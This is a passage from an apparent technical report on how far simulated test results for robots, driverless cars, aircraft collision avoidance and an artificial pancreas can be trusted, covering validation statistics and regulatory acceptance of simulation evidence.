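Because Asaadi and colleagues built and tested their runtime model in one flight simulator, a mistake in that simulator, such as wet tarmac without glare, would not show up in their results. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between what a metric shows in simulation and what it would show in the real system. It has four main sources, which distort different metrics:

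| Source | Example for the taxiing aircraft | Metrics it distorts most | What it may leave intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios: which conditions the tests include, and how often | Too few runs at dusk | Failure probability, average component error | The safety margin in any one run |
| Sensors: how the simulator renders camera images and other readings | No glare on wet tarmac | Component error, runtime confidence, and any closed-loop result that depends on them | Tests of a guard that doesn't use the camera |
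| Motion: how the machine responds to commands | Tyres that grip too well | Safety margins, failure probability, proved bounds | Component error on recorded images |
| Other agents: how people and vehicles react | A baggage tug that always gives way | Collision rates | Centreline-keeping on an empty runway |

If engineers know how often each condition occurs in use, they can correct for the first source by reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. Reweighting cannot correct for the other three sources because they change what happens within a scenario.

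Replaying recordings helps separate rendering errors from errors in the motion model. If engineers give the network real camera images from a taxi run, and then simulated images of the same positions, any change in its error comes from the rendering. If they send the recorded steering commands to the simulated aircraft and it takes a different path from the real one, the motion model is wrong.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, replayed commands in this way for a robot arm. They built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing learned robot policies, and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed the real arm's path. With two less accurate settings, a measure of how badly the simulator misranked the policies was two to three times as high. Changing the friction and mass of objects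 affected the ranking less, but moved success rates by up to 15%. An error of that size may be tolerable when choosing between policies, but an assurance case usually needs an accurate success rate.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of simulating other vehicles. In open-loop simulation, which takes fewer resources to run, they follow fixed paths, and in closed-loop simulation they react. At intersections, the two methods' results had a correlation of only about 0.43 on whether the time to collision fell below one second. A test with unresponsive traffic can therefore be a poor guide to near misses.

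### Why realistic images are not enough

A simulated image can look right to a person and still be wrong in a detail that affects the network's output. In SIMPLER, the Octo-Base policy never succeeded when the simulated robot arm had its original colours, but it succeeded 29.3% of the time with one set of colours adjusted to match the real arm.

Making part of the scene more realistic can even increase the gap. Li and colleagues tested three policies on opening and closing a drawer, and matched different parts of the simulated scene to photographs of the real one:

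| Parts matched to the real scene | Average gap between real and simulated success rates |
|---|---|
| None | 27.2 points |
| Drawer and robot | 32.8 points |
| Background | 19.8 points |
| Background and drawer | 25.3 points |
| Background, drawer and robot | 13.6 points |

Inconsistencies between the parts of a scene may confuse the policies. Nobody could have predicted these gaps from how realistic the images looked.

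The same problem affects learned simulators, also called world models. These neural networks generate the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands, so nobody has to build the scene or program its physics. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared generated videos with real runs of the same robot tasks. The videos came from 324,000 short generated segments, joined into episodes of 20 to 30 segments each. People scored each video from 0 to 3, giving 2 to a video with distorted objects but the correct outcome and 1 to a convincing video with the wrong outcome. Ma and colleagues conclude that a simulator's value for testing depends mainly on whether it keeps following the robot's commands over a long episode, and much less on how realistic it looks from moment to moment.

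Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) write in *AI Sandboxes* that fidelity is "fidelity to the dynamics that matter for the claim". A simulator with accurate lighting but a crude tyre model could be adequate for testing whether the taxiing network finds the centreline, but useless for estimating how often the aircraft slides off an icy runway. Engineers therefore need evidence that the specific metric they are using matches the real system for the component and use being assessed.

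They also need to renew that evidence when the system changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against assuming that evidence from one configuration remains valid after a material change. Retraining is such a change, because the new network may depend on an image detail that the old one ignored.

### Testing whether the metric agrees

The most direct test is to repeat the same conditions in reality and in simulation. Suppose engineers do this for 100 taxi runs, with these invented results:

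| | Simulated run passes | Simulated run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real run passes | 85 | 5 |
| Real run fails | 5 | 5 |

The real and simulated failure rates are both 10%, but the simulator reproduced only five of the ten real failures and predicted five others that did not happen in reality. These errors cancel out for this mixture of conditions. At another airport they might not, and the simulated rate could be badly wrong.

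In *The Sotif Meta-Algorithm*, Wagner, Carlson and Dwyer (2025) describe a safety method that uses hypothesis tests to compare metrics between simulation and reality, along with hazard analysis and fault trees. They updated the method after using it on commercial driverless vehicles.

The usual hypothesis test assumes that the simulated and real failure rates are equal, and rejects this only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. With few real runs, even an inaccurate simulator will often pass. Suppose the simulated failure rate is 10% and the real one is 20%. With 20 real runs, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference only if at least five runs fail. There is a 63% chance that fewer do, and the engineers would then report "no significant difference" even though the simulator shows half the real failure rate.

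An equivalence test is safer because it assumes that the simulated and real rates differ until the data show they are close enough. Engineers first choose the largest difference they could accept, such as three percentage points, and claim agreement only if the data rule out anything larger. For a failure rate near 10%, ruling out a difference of more than three points takes about 270 real runs, even if the observed rates are identical.

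Robotics researchers more often test several policies and ask whether simulation puts them in the right order. They mainly use three measures:

- The Pearson correlation, *r*, is 1 if simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line.
- The Spearman correlation, *ρ*, uses only the rankings and is 1 if they are identical.
- The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), proposed by Li and colleagues, also takes account of how serious each ranking mistake is. For each policy, one finds the pair it belongs to that simulation puts in the wrong order with the largest difference in real success. MMRV is the average of these differences, so 0 is best.

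All three can be perfect when every failure rate is wrong. Here are four invented versions of the taxiing network:

| Version | Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 2% |
| C | 15% | 3% |
| D | 20% | 4% |

Both correlations are 1 and the MMRV is 0. A developer using this simulator to choose a version would correctly choose A. But if the requirement were a failure rate of at most 4%, all four versions would pass in simulation and fail in reality.

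Correlation can also be low when the simulated rates are close to the real ones. If the real rates were 10%, 11%, 12% and 13%, and the simulated ones 11%, 10%, 13% and 12%, both correlations would be only 0.6, even though every simulated rate would be within one percentage point of the real rate. The MMRV would be just 0.01, because the ranking mistakes involve small differences. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also notes that the Pearson correlation can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates.

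Li and colleagues say they want to preserve the relative performance of policies, not reproduce their exact behaviour. That is a reasonable goal for research, but an assurance case that uses a failure probability needs the simulated and real failure rates to agree.

### What tests of physics simulators found

Li and colleagues compared SIMPLER with real robots over about 1,500 episodes. For six policies on one type of robot, averaged over three groups of tasks, they compared three ways to predict real performance:

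| Method | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with appearance matched to the real scene | 0.92 | 0.056 |
| Average over simulations with varied appearance | 0.78 | 0.143 |
| Prediction error on recorded demonstrations | 0.31 | 0.375 |

The last row is an open-loop score. Its poor result agrees with the driving studies that found little relation between prediction error and closed-loop performance.

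SIMPLER also reproduced some of the policies' weaknesses. New plain table colours reduced real success by an average of 4% and simulated success by 2%, while new patterned tables reduced them by 25% and 24%. In simulation, Octo-Base was sensitive to the colour of the robot arm, and another policy was much less so. Li and colleagues predicted the same difference on the real robot, and found it when they wrapped the arm in gift paper. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to known results, because the prediction could have been wrong.

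However, rank agreement can stay the same while accuracy changes substantially. In the drawer tests, five of the seven combinations of matched parts had the same MMRV, although the average gap in success rates ranged from about 20 to 33 points.

### What tests of learned simulators found

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight policies for a two-armed robot in a simulator made by training Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator, further on robot data. The tests covered five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each policy ran in closed loop inside the generated video for eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones but were lower.

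The researchers then edited the scenes to include a new background, a small or large toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and built matching scenes for the real robot. For the strongest policy, simulation correctly ordered these changes by difficulty. Comparing policies on unfamiliar objects was harder because all the policies did badly. The study used more than 1,600 real trials.

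The simulator also helped to find dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same things in tests with props. Because these failures came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often the robot would behave this way. The generator can also produce errors, as in one video where an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

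Later studies found simulators that overestimated success instead. Success rates in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were slightly too high on three of four tasks, and both simulators tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they are in reality. One cause, according to *DreamTrue* (2026), is that existing models sometimes show a failed grasp as a success. The line fitted to these models' results predicts a success rate of nearly 9% for a policy that never succeeds. Because some learned simulators are too pessimistic and others too optimistic, engineers can't apply a standard safety factor and have to measure each simulator's bias.

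Overall figures can hide larger errors in individual cases. *DreamTrue*'s own simulator overstated success by only 0.4 points overall, or one trajectory in 240, but its error averaged 7.1 points for individual combinations of task, policy and difficulty, compared with 12.9 for the baseline. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a reference simulator had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 across eight policies, yet it understated the success of the three best, which a developer would most want to compare, by 12 to 18 points. *PrimeSim*'s own simulator ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. Both papers used a physics simulator as ground truth, so their figures don't measure any gap between that simulator and a real robot.

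*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) uses real robots and reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. However, its simulator predicts the later images from the first one and the policy's sequence of commands. The policy never has to react to a generated image, so its errors can't compound with the simulator's as they would in closed loop. The language model GPT-5 judged whether the generated videos showed success, so the results also depend on its accuracy.

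*RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in closed-loop simulation and compared their rankings with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real robot tests. The rankings matched closely, and the correlation improved with more simulated trials, so some of the disagreement in small studies may be random noise rather than a fault in the simulator. The comparison took 100 GPU-hours on high-end hardware.

The shortage of real runs is a more serious limit for assurance. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, based on 20 real runs per policy. Even if a policy succeeds in all 20, its true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. *Persistent Robot World Models* used only five real runs for each task and policy. *PlayWorld* also compares the types of failure, which is useful because a simulator can match the real failure rate while producing different types of failure.

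A high correlation is also easier to achieve when the policies' success rates differ widely, and those in *PrimeSim* ranged from 29% to 85%. An assurance case concerns a system that nearly always succeeds. Agreement between simulated and real results over the *PrimeSim* range provides very little evidence about whether such a system fails once in 100 runs or once in 10,000.

### NVIDIA's account of its own method

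NVIDIA, which sells chips and simulation software for self-driving cars, has published a brief on how it assembles safety evidence, *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* by Topan, Anand and colleagues. The brief matches the type of simulation to each safety claim. It accepts open-loop replay of recorded sensor data for counting false emergency braking, because an unwarranted braking command is already the failure. For counting collisions while turning across traffic, it requires closed-loop simulation with realistic sensor data and other vehicles that respond to the car.

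The example requirement for such turns is at most one serious conflict in 20,000 hours of operation. By the rule of 3/*n*, showing that this is met takes about 60,000 hours without such a conflict, drawn from the same mix of conditions that customers will meet. Engineers can then simulate only the parts of those hours with relevant intersections. After release, data from customers' cars can show whether the assumed mix was right.

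Engineers measure a simulator's realism by re-creating a real drive in simulation with the same vehicle build, software and sensor inputs. They treat any difference in the result as part of the gap between simulation and reality, record it separately for each safety claim, and repeat the check as the simulator and the car's software change. The brief says the safety argument must account for these gaps and for errors in automatic labelling.

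This procedure is sensible, but it tests the simulator only along the path the car actually took. When the car does something else in closed loop, the simulator has to generate camera views and driver reactions that were never recorded. Agreement with the recording is only weak evidence that these are accurate. Engineers could test this directly by driving through the same real junction in two different ways, using the recording of one drive to simulate the other, and comparing the simulation with what happened on the second drive.

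The brief is NVIDIA's description of its own products. It gives no measured gaps between simulation and reality, and no gap size above which NVIDIA would reject a simulator.

### Correcting the simulated figure with real runs

If engineers have some paired runs, they can use them to correct the simulated figure as well as to check it. Suppose 2% of 10,000 simulated taxi runs fail. The engineers also carry out 200 real runs and simulate each of them under the same conditions. Of these 200 pairs, 10 real runs fail (5%) and 6 simulated runs fail (3%). The corrected failure rate is the simulated average plus the average difference between real and simulated results:

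2% + (5% − 3%) = 4%.

The corrected estimate is lower than the 5% from real runs alone because it partly adjusts for how hard the 200 paired conditions were. By chance, these were probably harder than average, since their failure rate in simulation was 3%, compared with 2% overall.

To see how much it helps, let *F* be 1 if the real run fails and 0 otherwise, and let *G* be the same for the simulated run. Engineers have *n* pairs and *k* additional simulated runs. They can also multiply the simulated results by a weight β:

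estimate = β × (average of *G* over the *k* runs) + (average of *F* − β*G* over the *n* pairs).

On average, the two terms with β cancel out and leave the real failure rate. This is true even if the simulator is badly biased, provided that the paired and additional runs come from the same distribution of conditions. If *k* is very large, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(*F*) − 2β Cov(*F*, *G*) + β² Var(*G*)] / *n*.

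This is smallest when β = Cov(*F*, *G*) / Var(*G*), which gives

Var(*F*) (1 − ρ²) / *n*,

where ρ is now the correlation between the real and simulated results of individual runs. Real runs alone have a variance of Var(*F*) / *n*, so the correction multiplies it by 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.9, this is 0.19, and the engineers need 5.3 times fewer real tests for the same precision.

Statisticians call this the method of control variates. Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. Its basic form fixes the weight at 1, as in the example above. The table shows how many real tests each method needs, as a share of the number needed without simulation. The last column assumes that real and simulated results have the same variance.

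| Correlation between paired runs | Real tests needed with the best weight | Real tests needed with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 99.5% | 186% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.72 | 48% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 2% |

With a weight of 1, a poor simulator makes the estimate worse than it would be without a simulator. The best weight avoids this in theory, but engineers have to estimate it from the same few pairs.

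The correlation in this table is measured run by run, unlike the correlation across policies that researchers report. A simulator could give every policy exactly the right success rate, and so have a correlation of 1 across policies, yet predict which individual runs fail no better than chance. Its run-by-run correlation would then be zero, and pairing simulated runs with real ones would not reduce the number of real tests needed. Pairing would not help either if the paired runs were merely similar and their differences were enough to change the outcome.

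### How many real tests this has saved

Luo and colleagues tested control variates on real driving recordings and an internal simulator that reconstructs the recorded scenes. For intersections, they had 138 real episodes paired with simulated ones, and 781 additional simulated episodes. They estimated the average nearest distance to another vehicle. Across the pairs, the real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real episodes for the same precision, nearly six times the 138 they used.

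The number of simulated episodes was the main limit here. With *k* additional simulated runs, the variance factor is 1 − ρ²*k*/(*k* + *n*), so even a perfect simulator would have reduced the number of real tests needed by a factor of only 6.7. The very high correlation may be partly due to the metric, because the nearest distance to another car depends heavily on where the other cars were, and the simulator takes their positions from the recording.

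The result was much less favourable for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues compared its real and simulated errors in following speed commands over 200 paired runs. The correlation was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by less than 1%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They state that the same precision without simulation would have required 38% more real tests. That figure seems to compare 200 real tests with the 145 pairs needed for the estimate, leaving out the 50 training pairs, which bring the total to 195. The variances they report differ by only about 6%, which is also the actual saving in tests.

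Luo and colleagues note that the same calculation works if the extra data come from logs of an earlier version of the system instead of a simulator, as long as the two versions' results correlate under the same conditions.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects. Their method, SureSim, gives intervals that are valid for any number of runs, as long as its assumptions hold. They tested three cases with 60 pairs each:

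| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between pairs | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three of those four positions | About −0.05 | None |

In the first case, the interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160, on a scale from 0 to 1. The savings are smaller than the formula suggests for large samples, and one drawback of the guarantee is that it widens the intervals.

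The last two rows differ only in that Badithela and colleagues removed the hardest starting position. Most of the correlation had apparently come from the simulator correctly predicting that this position was hard. Among the easier positions, it could not predict which objects the robot would fail to pick up. Engineers may have the same problem as a system improves, because they will already have fixed the failures that simulation predicts well.

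Pairing simulated results with real ones was difficult. The policies contain some randomness, so Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in simulation and in the real trials. A tiny difference in placement could also change the outcome, so they averaged 20 simulated runs from positions within a 2 cm square around the real one. Even then, repeated real trials from the same position could end differently.

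Badithela and colleagues' additional simulated runs did not fully meet the method's main assumption. The paired objects came from a collection of about 120 real ones, mostly toy kitchen items, but the additional objects came from a library of about 2,100 digital models, filtered for similarity. If simulated scores were five points higher on average for the library objects than for the paired ones, then with 60 pairs and 700 additional runs the estimate would be about 4.6 points too high. The stated confidence doesn't account for this error. They say that one large collection of real objects with matching digital models would be ideal, but that none exists.

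They also warn that intervals based on control variates, as in Sim2Val, can be too narrow because engineers estimate the variance from a small number of pairs and may underestimate it. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality, the intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulated runs increased. Adding simulated runs can therefore make an assurance figure look more certain while making its stated confidence less reliable.

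### Why the correction does little for rare failures

Suppose the taxiing aircraft fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs, both in reality and in simulation, and the simulator reproduces half of the real failures. Both runs in a pair then fail with probability 0.0005, and the correlation is

ρ = (0.0005 − 0.001²) / (0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.5.

Here 1 − ρ² is 0.75, so the number of real tests falls by only a quarter. Measuring this failure rate to within 10% would take about 75,000 real runs instead of 100,000.

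For rare failures, ρ² is approximately the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, multiplied by the share of simulated failures that also occur in reality. If both shares are 90%, ρ² is 0.81 and engineers need 5.3 times fewer real tests. If the simulator reproduces every real failure but nine out of ten simulated failures are false alarms, ρ² is only 0.1 and engineers need about 10% fewer real tests. A deliberately pessimistic simulator may therefore be good for finding problems, but it does little to reduce real testing.

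Luo and colleagues state that their method covers average performance, and they leave measures of rare, extreme outcomes to future work. Using a continuous quantity such as nearest distance can greatly reduce the testing needed, because every run contributes information. But the average distance can stay the same even if the few closest approaches become collisions.

Engineers also can't measure the correlation without seeing some real failures. In 1,000 pairs, there is a 37% chance of no real failure. If none occurs, the estimated variance of *F* is zero, so the usual formula gives an interval with no width, as if the failure rate were known exactly.

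A valid bound on the real failure rate has to treat two kinds of failure separately. Real failures that the simulator reproduces can't be more common than simulated failures, so cheap simulated runs can put an upper limit on their rate. Real failures that the simulator misses appear only in real runs. After 3,000 pairs of simulated and real runs without a failure, the rate of these missed failures could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), the same bound that 3,000 real runs would give without a simulator.

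## Where has simulated evidence been accepted, and did it hold up?

Despite these limits, authorities have accepted simulated evidence in aviation, medicine and driving. The aviation and medical cases below show how well a simulated metric can work, but their decision logic did not come from training data, so they provide little evidence about AI components.

### The risk ratio

A collision avoidance system is an aircraft's last protection against hitting another aircraft. It tells the pilots to climb or descend in roughly the final minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main systems. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry, follows rules that engineers wrote. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the penalty for each possible manoeuvre in a table and picks the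 one with the lowest. An optimisation program computed the table by working backwards from collisions, using a model of how aircraft move and pilots respond.

Real mid-air collisions are too rare to be a useful measure, so engineers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues put the chance that such an event is an actual collision at under 10%. The usual safety metric is the risk ratio:

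risk ratio = Pr(near mid-air collision with the system) / Pr(near mid-air collision without it).

In an invented example, engineers simulate 500,000 encounters without the system, and 5,000 end in a near mid-air collision. They then repeat them with the system switched on. Of the original 5,000 near mid-air collisions, 450 still occur, and the system's manoeuvres cause 150 new ones. The risk ratio is (450 + 150) / 5,000, or 0.12.

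*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) splits the risk ratio into an unresolved part (here 0.09) and an induced part (0.03). Some induced events are normal, but many could mean that the logic itself is creating a hazard. If the engineers used importance sampling to choose the encounters, they add up the events' weights instead of counting the events.

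The ratio has a practical advantage over a failure rate per flight hour, because it doesn't depend on how often encounters happen. If twice as many aircraft pairs meet, near mid-air collisions double both with and without the system, so the ratio stays the same. But it does depend on the mix of encounters, and it doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. With a ratio of 0.12, an airspace that would have one near mid-air collision per 100,000 flight hours without the system still has one per 830,000 with it.

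### Encounters built from radar data

The mix comes from an encounter model, a probability model of how aircraft behave when they are close to each other. It plays the part of the operational profile. For ACAS X, developers used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Katz and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Find the encounters in the radar tracks and extract quantities such as altitude, speed and climb rate.
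2. Fit a Bayesian network to the starting conditions. This keeps the dependencies between quantities, for example that aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster.
3. Fit a second network that describes how each quantity changes from one moment to the next.
4. Draw a starting condition from the first network and use the second to extend it into a full encounter.

Air traffic controllers' instructions affect both aircraft, so the model generates the two paths together when controllers are involved. For aircraft flying by sight without such instructions, it can generate each path separately and then combine them.

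Radar data can't cover aircraft that hardly anyone flies yet, so modellers may have to rely on expert judgement instead. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) also uses a set of encounters designed to test aircraft that hover. It describes its encounter sets as generally accepted standards for measuring collision avoidance systems. A shared set makes it easier to compare two systems, but any error in the set affects both results.

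### What the simulations found, and who accepted them

Katz and colleagues report earlier simulation results in which TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.125) when one aircraft had it, and by a factor of about 62 (a risk ratio of about 0.016) when both had it and their pilots responded. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which built the American encounter models, drew 500,000 encounters to test TCAS version 7.1 with different combinations of equipment and pilot response.

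*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that a near mid-air collision was 17% to 54% less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS on large sets of encounters. If TCAS had a risk ratio of 0.125 on all of these sets, ACAS X would have one of roughly 0.06 to 0.10. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxis, uses a much lower risk ratio of 0.005, but takes it as an input and does not simulate ACAS X. A risk ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which encounters, equipment and pilot behaviour it is based on.

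RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. Its committees include regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions. Others in the field often evaluate a design independently. The published standard contains the logic as computer code. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then tells manufacturers how to build compliant units, and they need approval to install one on each type of aircraft.

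Flight tests supported the simulations but did not replace them as the basis for the claim about rare collisions. During development, the team for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters. Katz and colleagues write that such flights aren't intended to show that a system meets its safety requirements. They were useful for checking the simulation tools and finding problems, including some that pilots noticed. The system then flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary operations, which led to changes in its traffic alerts and its tracking of other aircraft.

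### What happened in service

Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, a rate nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. Katz and colleagues consider TCAS an important contributor, but air traffic control, training and procedures improved too. At the current 75 million flight hours a year, that is about one collision every nine years, which is far too few to tell whether TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of 62 rather than 30.

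Operational use has revealed more about the assumptions. The designers of TCAS assumed aircraft performance and traffic densities typical of the 1990s. As traffic grew, the system issued many unnecessary alerts, especially near busy airports. This showed that an accepted simulation can become out of date, though not that the original risk ratio was wrong for the original traffic.

Pilot response was another weak assumption. When TCAS projects the effect of a manoeuvre, it assumes that the pilot starts to respond after five seconds. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. Suppose a system has a risk ratio of 0.05 when pilots always comply, and they ignore 40% of advisories at random. If ignored advisories leave the original risk unchanged, the ratio rises to

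0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.43.

Pilots' responses also vary between encounters. In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss used radar recordings to model how the response depends on the situation. They warn that simulations that use the same response model for every encounter can underestimate the risk in those where pilots are unlikely to comply.

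A risk ratio applies only to the encounters and aircraft it was calculated for. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues state that TCAS performed as intended, and they cite the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters. A version for helicopters, ACAS Xr, is in development.

The simulated evidence for TCAS and ACAS X was good enough to guide design and to compare the two systems. It is still uncertain whether the exact ratios are right, and we may never be able to tell from service data.

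### When a neural network replaces the table

The ACAS X table is large, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce it in less memory, which puts a learned component in the decision logic. According to Katz and colleagues, these networks became one of the first applications for tools that prove properties of neural networks. For example, such a tool can check that the network always advises a climb when both aircraft are in level flight and the other aircraft is below.

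The table's risk ratio may not hold for the network. Suppose the table gives climbing a cost of 10.0 and descending a cost of 10.2, and the network's values are wrong by up to 0.3. The network may then give descending the lower cost. One such reversal may do little harm, because the table rated the two options almost equally. But if the lower-cost option keeps changing as the aircraft approach each other, the pilot may get contradictory instructions. The average error in the costs would not reveal this. Engineers would need to rerun the encounters using the network and calculate a new risk ratio.

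### Virtual patients instead of animals

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that sets the dose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can make a patient lose consciousness. The controllers in the first trials were conventional control algorithms, not trained networks.

On 18 January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials. According to slides by Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers, three months later the FDA approved a human trial based entirely on simulated evidence. UVA Health, the University of Virginia's health system, said this cut development time from several years to six months.

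The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Their metabolisms differ, so the same insulin dose affects them differently. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) also describes models of the errors in three commercial glucose sensors and of insulin delivery by two commercial pumps. In a virtual trial, the controller receives an imperfect glucose reading and chooses a dose, and the simulator calculates how the patient's glucose changes. Developers can then measure how long glucose stays within a target range and how often it falls too low.

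The FDA accepted the simulator only for preclinical tests of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop controllers, after it had adequately reproduced how patients' glucose varies after meals. Simulation could justify starting a human trial but not replace it. If a controller did worse in people than in the simulator, doctors could find out during the supervised trial, before the controller was sold.

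*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces*, a later paper by the simulator's developers, reports that hypoglycaemia, one of the most dangerous outcomes, was much more frequent in closed-loop trials with patients than in virtual trials.

An error like this can lead developers to choose the wrong controller. In an invented example, one controller aims for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL and another for 110 mg/dL. In simulation, the first causes 0.2 episodes of hypoglycaemia per patient each week and the second causes 0.3. The second looks attractive because it reduces high glucose levels. If the real figures are 1 and 3, most doctors would prefer the first.

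The developers revised the simulator and report that its glucose traces match those from a clinical trial. This comparison is better evidence than the original meal tests, at least for patients and conditions like those in the trial.

The regulator's decision still looks reasonable, because the simulator helped researchers start trials sooner and the trials exposed the simulator's error. The same evidence would not have been enough to justify selling a controller without human tests.

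### What the EU requires of a driving simulator

Driverless cars usually rely on learned perception, so simulated evidence about them concerns AI components. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type-approval of the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Type-approval is the permission a manufacturer needs for a vehicle design. The regulation covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking.

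The vehicle must not pose an "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers can use simulation as part of the evidence, along with physical tests and documents about their safety processes. They have to show that their simulation tools are credible:

- They must explain the assumptions and limitations of the tools, and justify why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the purpose of the test.
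- They must check the code, estimate numerical errors and find out which inputs affect the results most.
- They must compare simulated and real results in listed scenarios, using measures such as detection rate, speed or time to collision.
- They must estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, and work out how much uncertainty this produces in the results.
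- They must store every version of the tools used for certification, and be able to repeat a random simulation exactly.

If the simulation results are uncertain, the manufacturer may need to add a safety margin. For example, a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 1 m before a pedestrian. Its braking distance is 12.1 m. If the real brakes might achieve only 7.5 m/s², the car needs another 0.8 m to stop. If the real sensors might also react 0.05 seconds later than the simulated ones, it travels a further 0.7 m before braking. The extra 1.5 m exceeds the 1 m margin, so the simulated pass does not show that the real car would stop in time.

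The regulation sets no general limit on the gap between simulation and reality. Manufacturers define the required level of agreement for their own tools, and the approval authority assesses their documentation and may run physical tests. This flexibility makes sense because a parking system and a bus need different simulators, but it relies heavily on the judgement of an authority that may know less about the simulator than the company that built it.

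The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the tools to perform "in the same manner" in other scenarios, and this requirement is particularly hard to meet. A manufacturer can support the claim with physics and with tests in varied conditions, but agreement between simulation and real-world tests at 100 junctions doesn't prove that they will agree at a junction with a new kind of glare.

The EU has so far limited registrations of these vehicles to 1,500 a year for each type under its small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adopted in March 2026, adds safety requirements for automated valet parking so that the EU can lift the limit for that use first. Vehicles with automated valet parking may drive themselves at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. Starting with slow vehicles in car parks reduces the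 harm if the simulated evidence is wrong.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria and that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also monitor performance after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that a late amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

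Like the EU regulation, the UN rules rely heavily on the manufacturer's argument. In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case (another name for an assurance case) and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in the Korea Herald, countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such recognition. A UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, although WAM reported the same week that they would take effect in about a month.

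The new rules set out how to judge evidence, but they don't show that any particular simulator is accurate. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations as well as motorsport, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but cautions against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Comparing the forecast with the road

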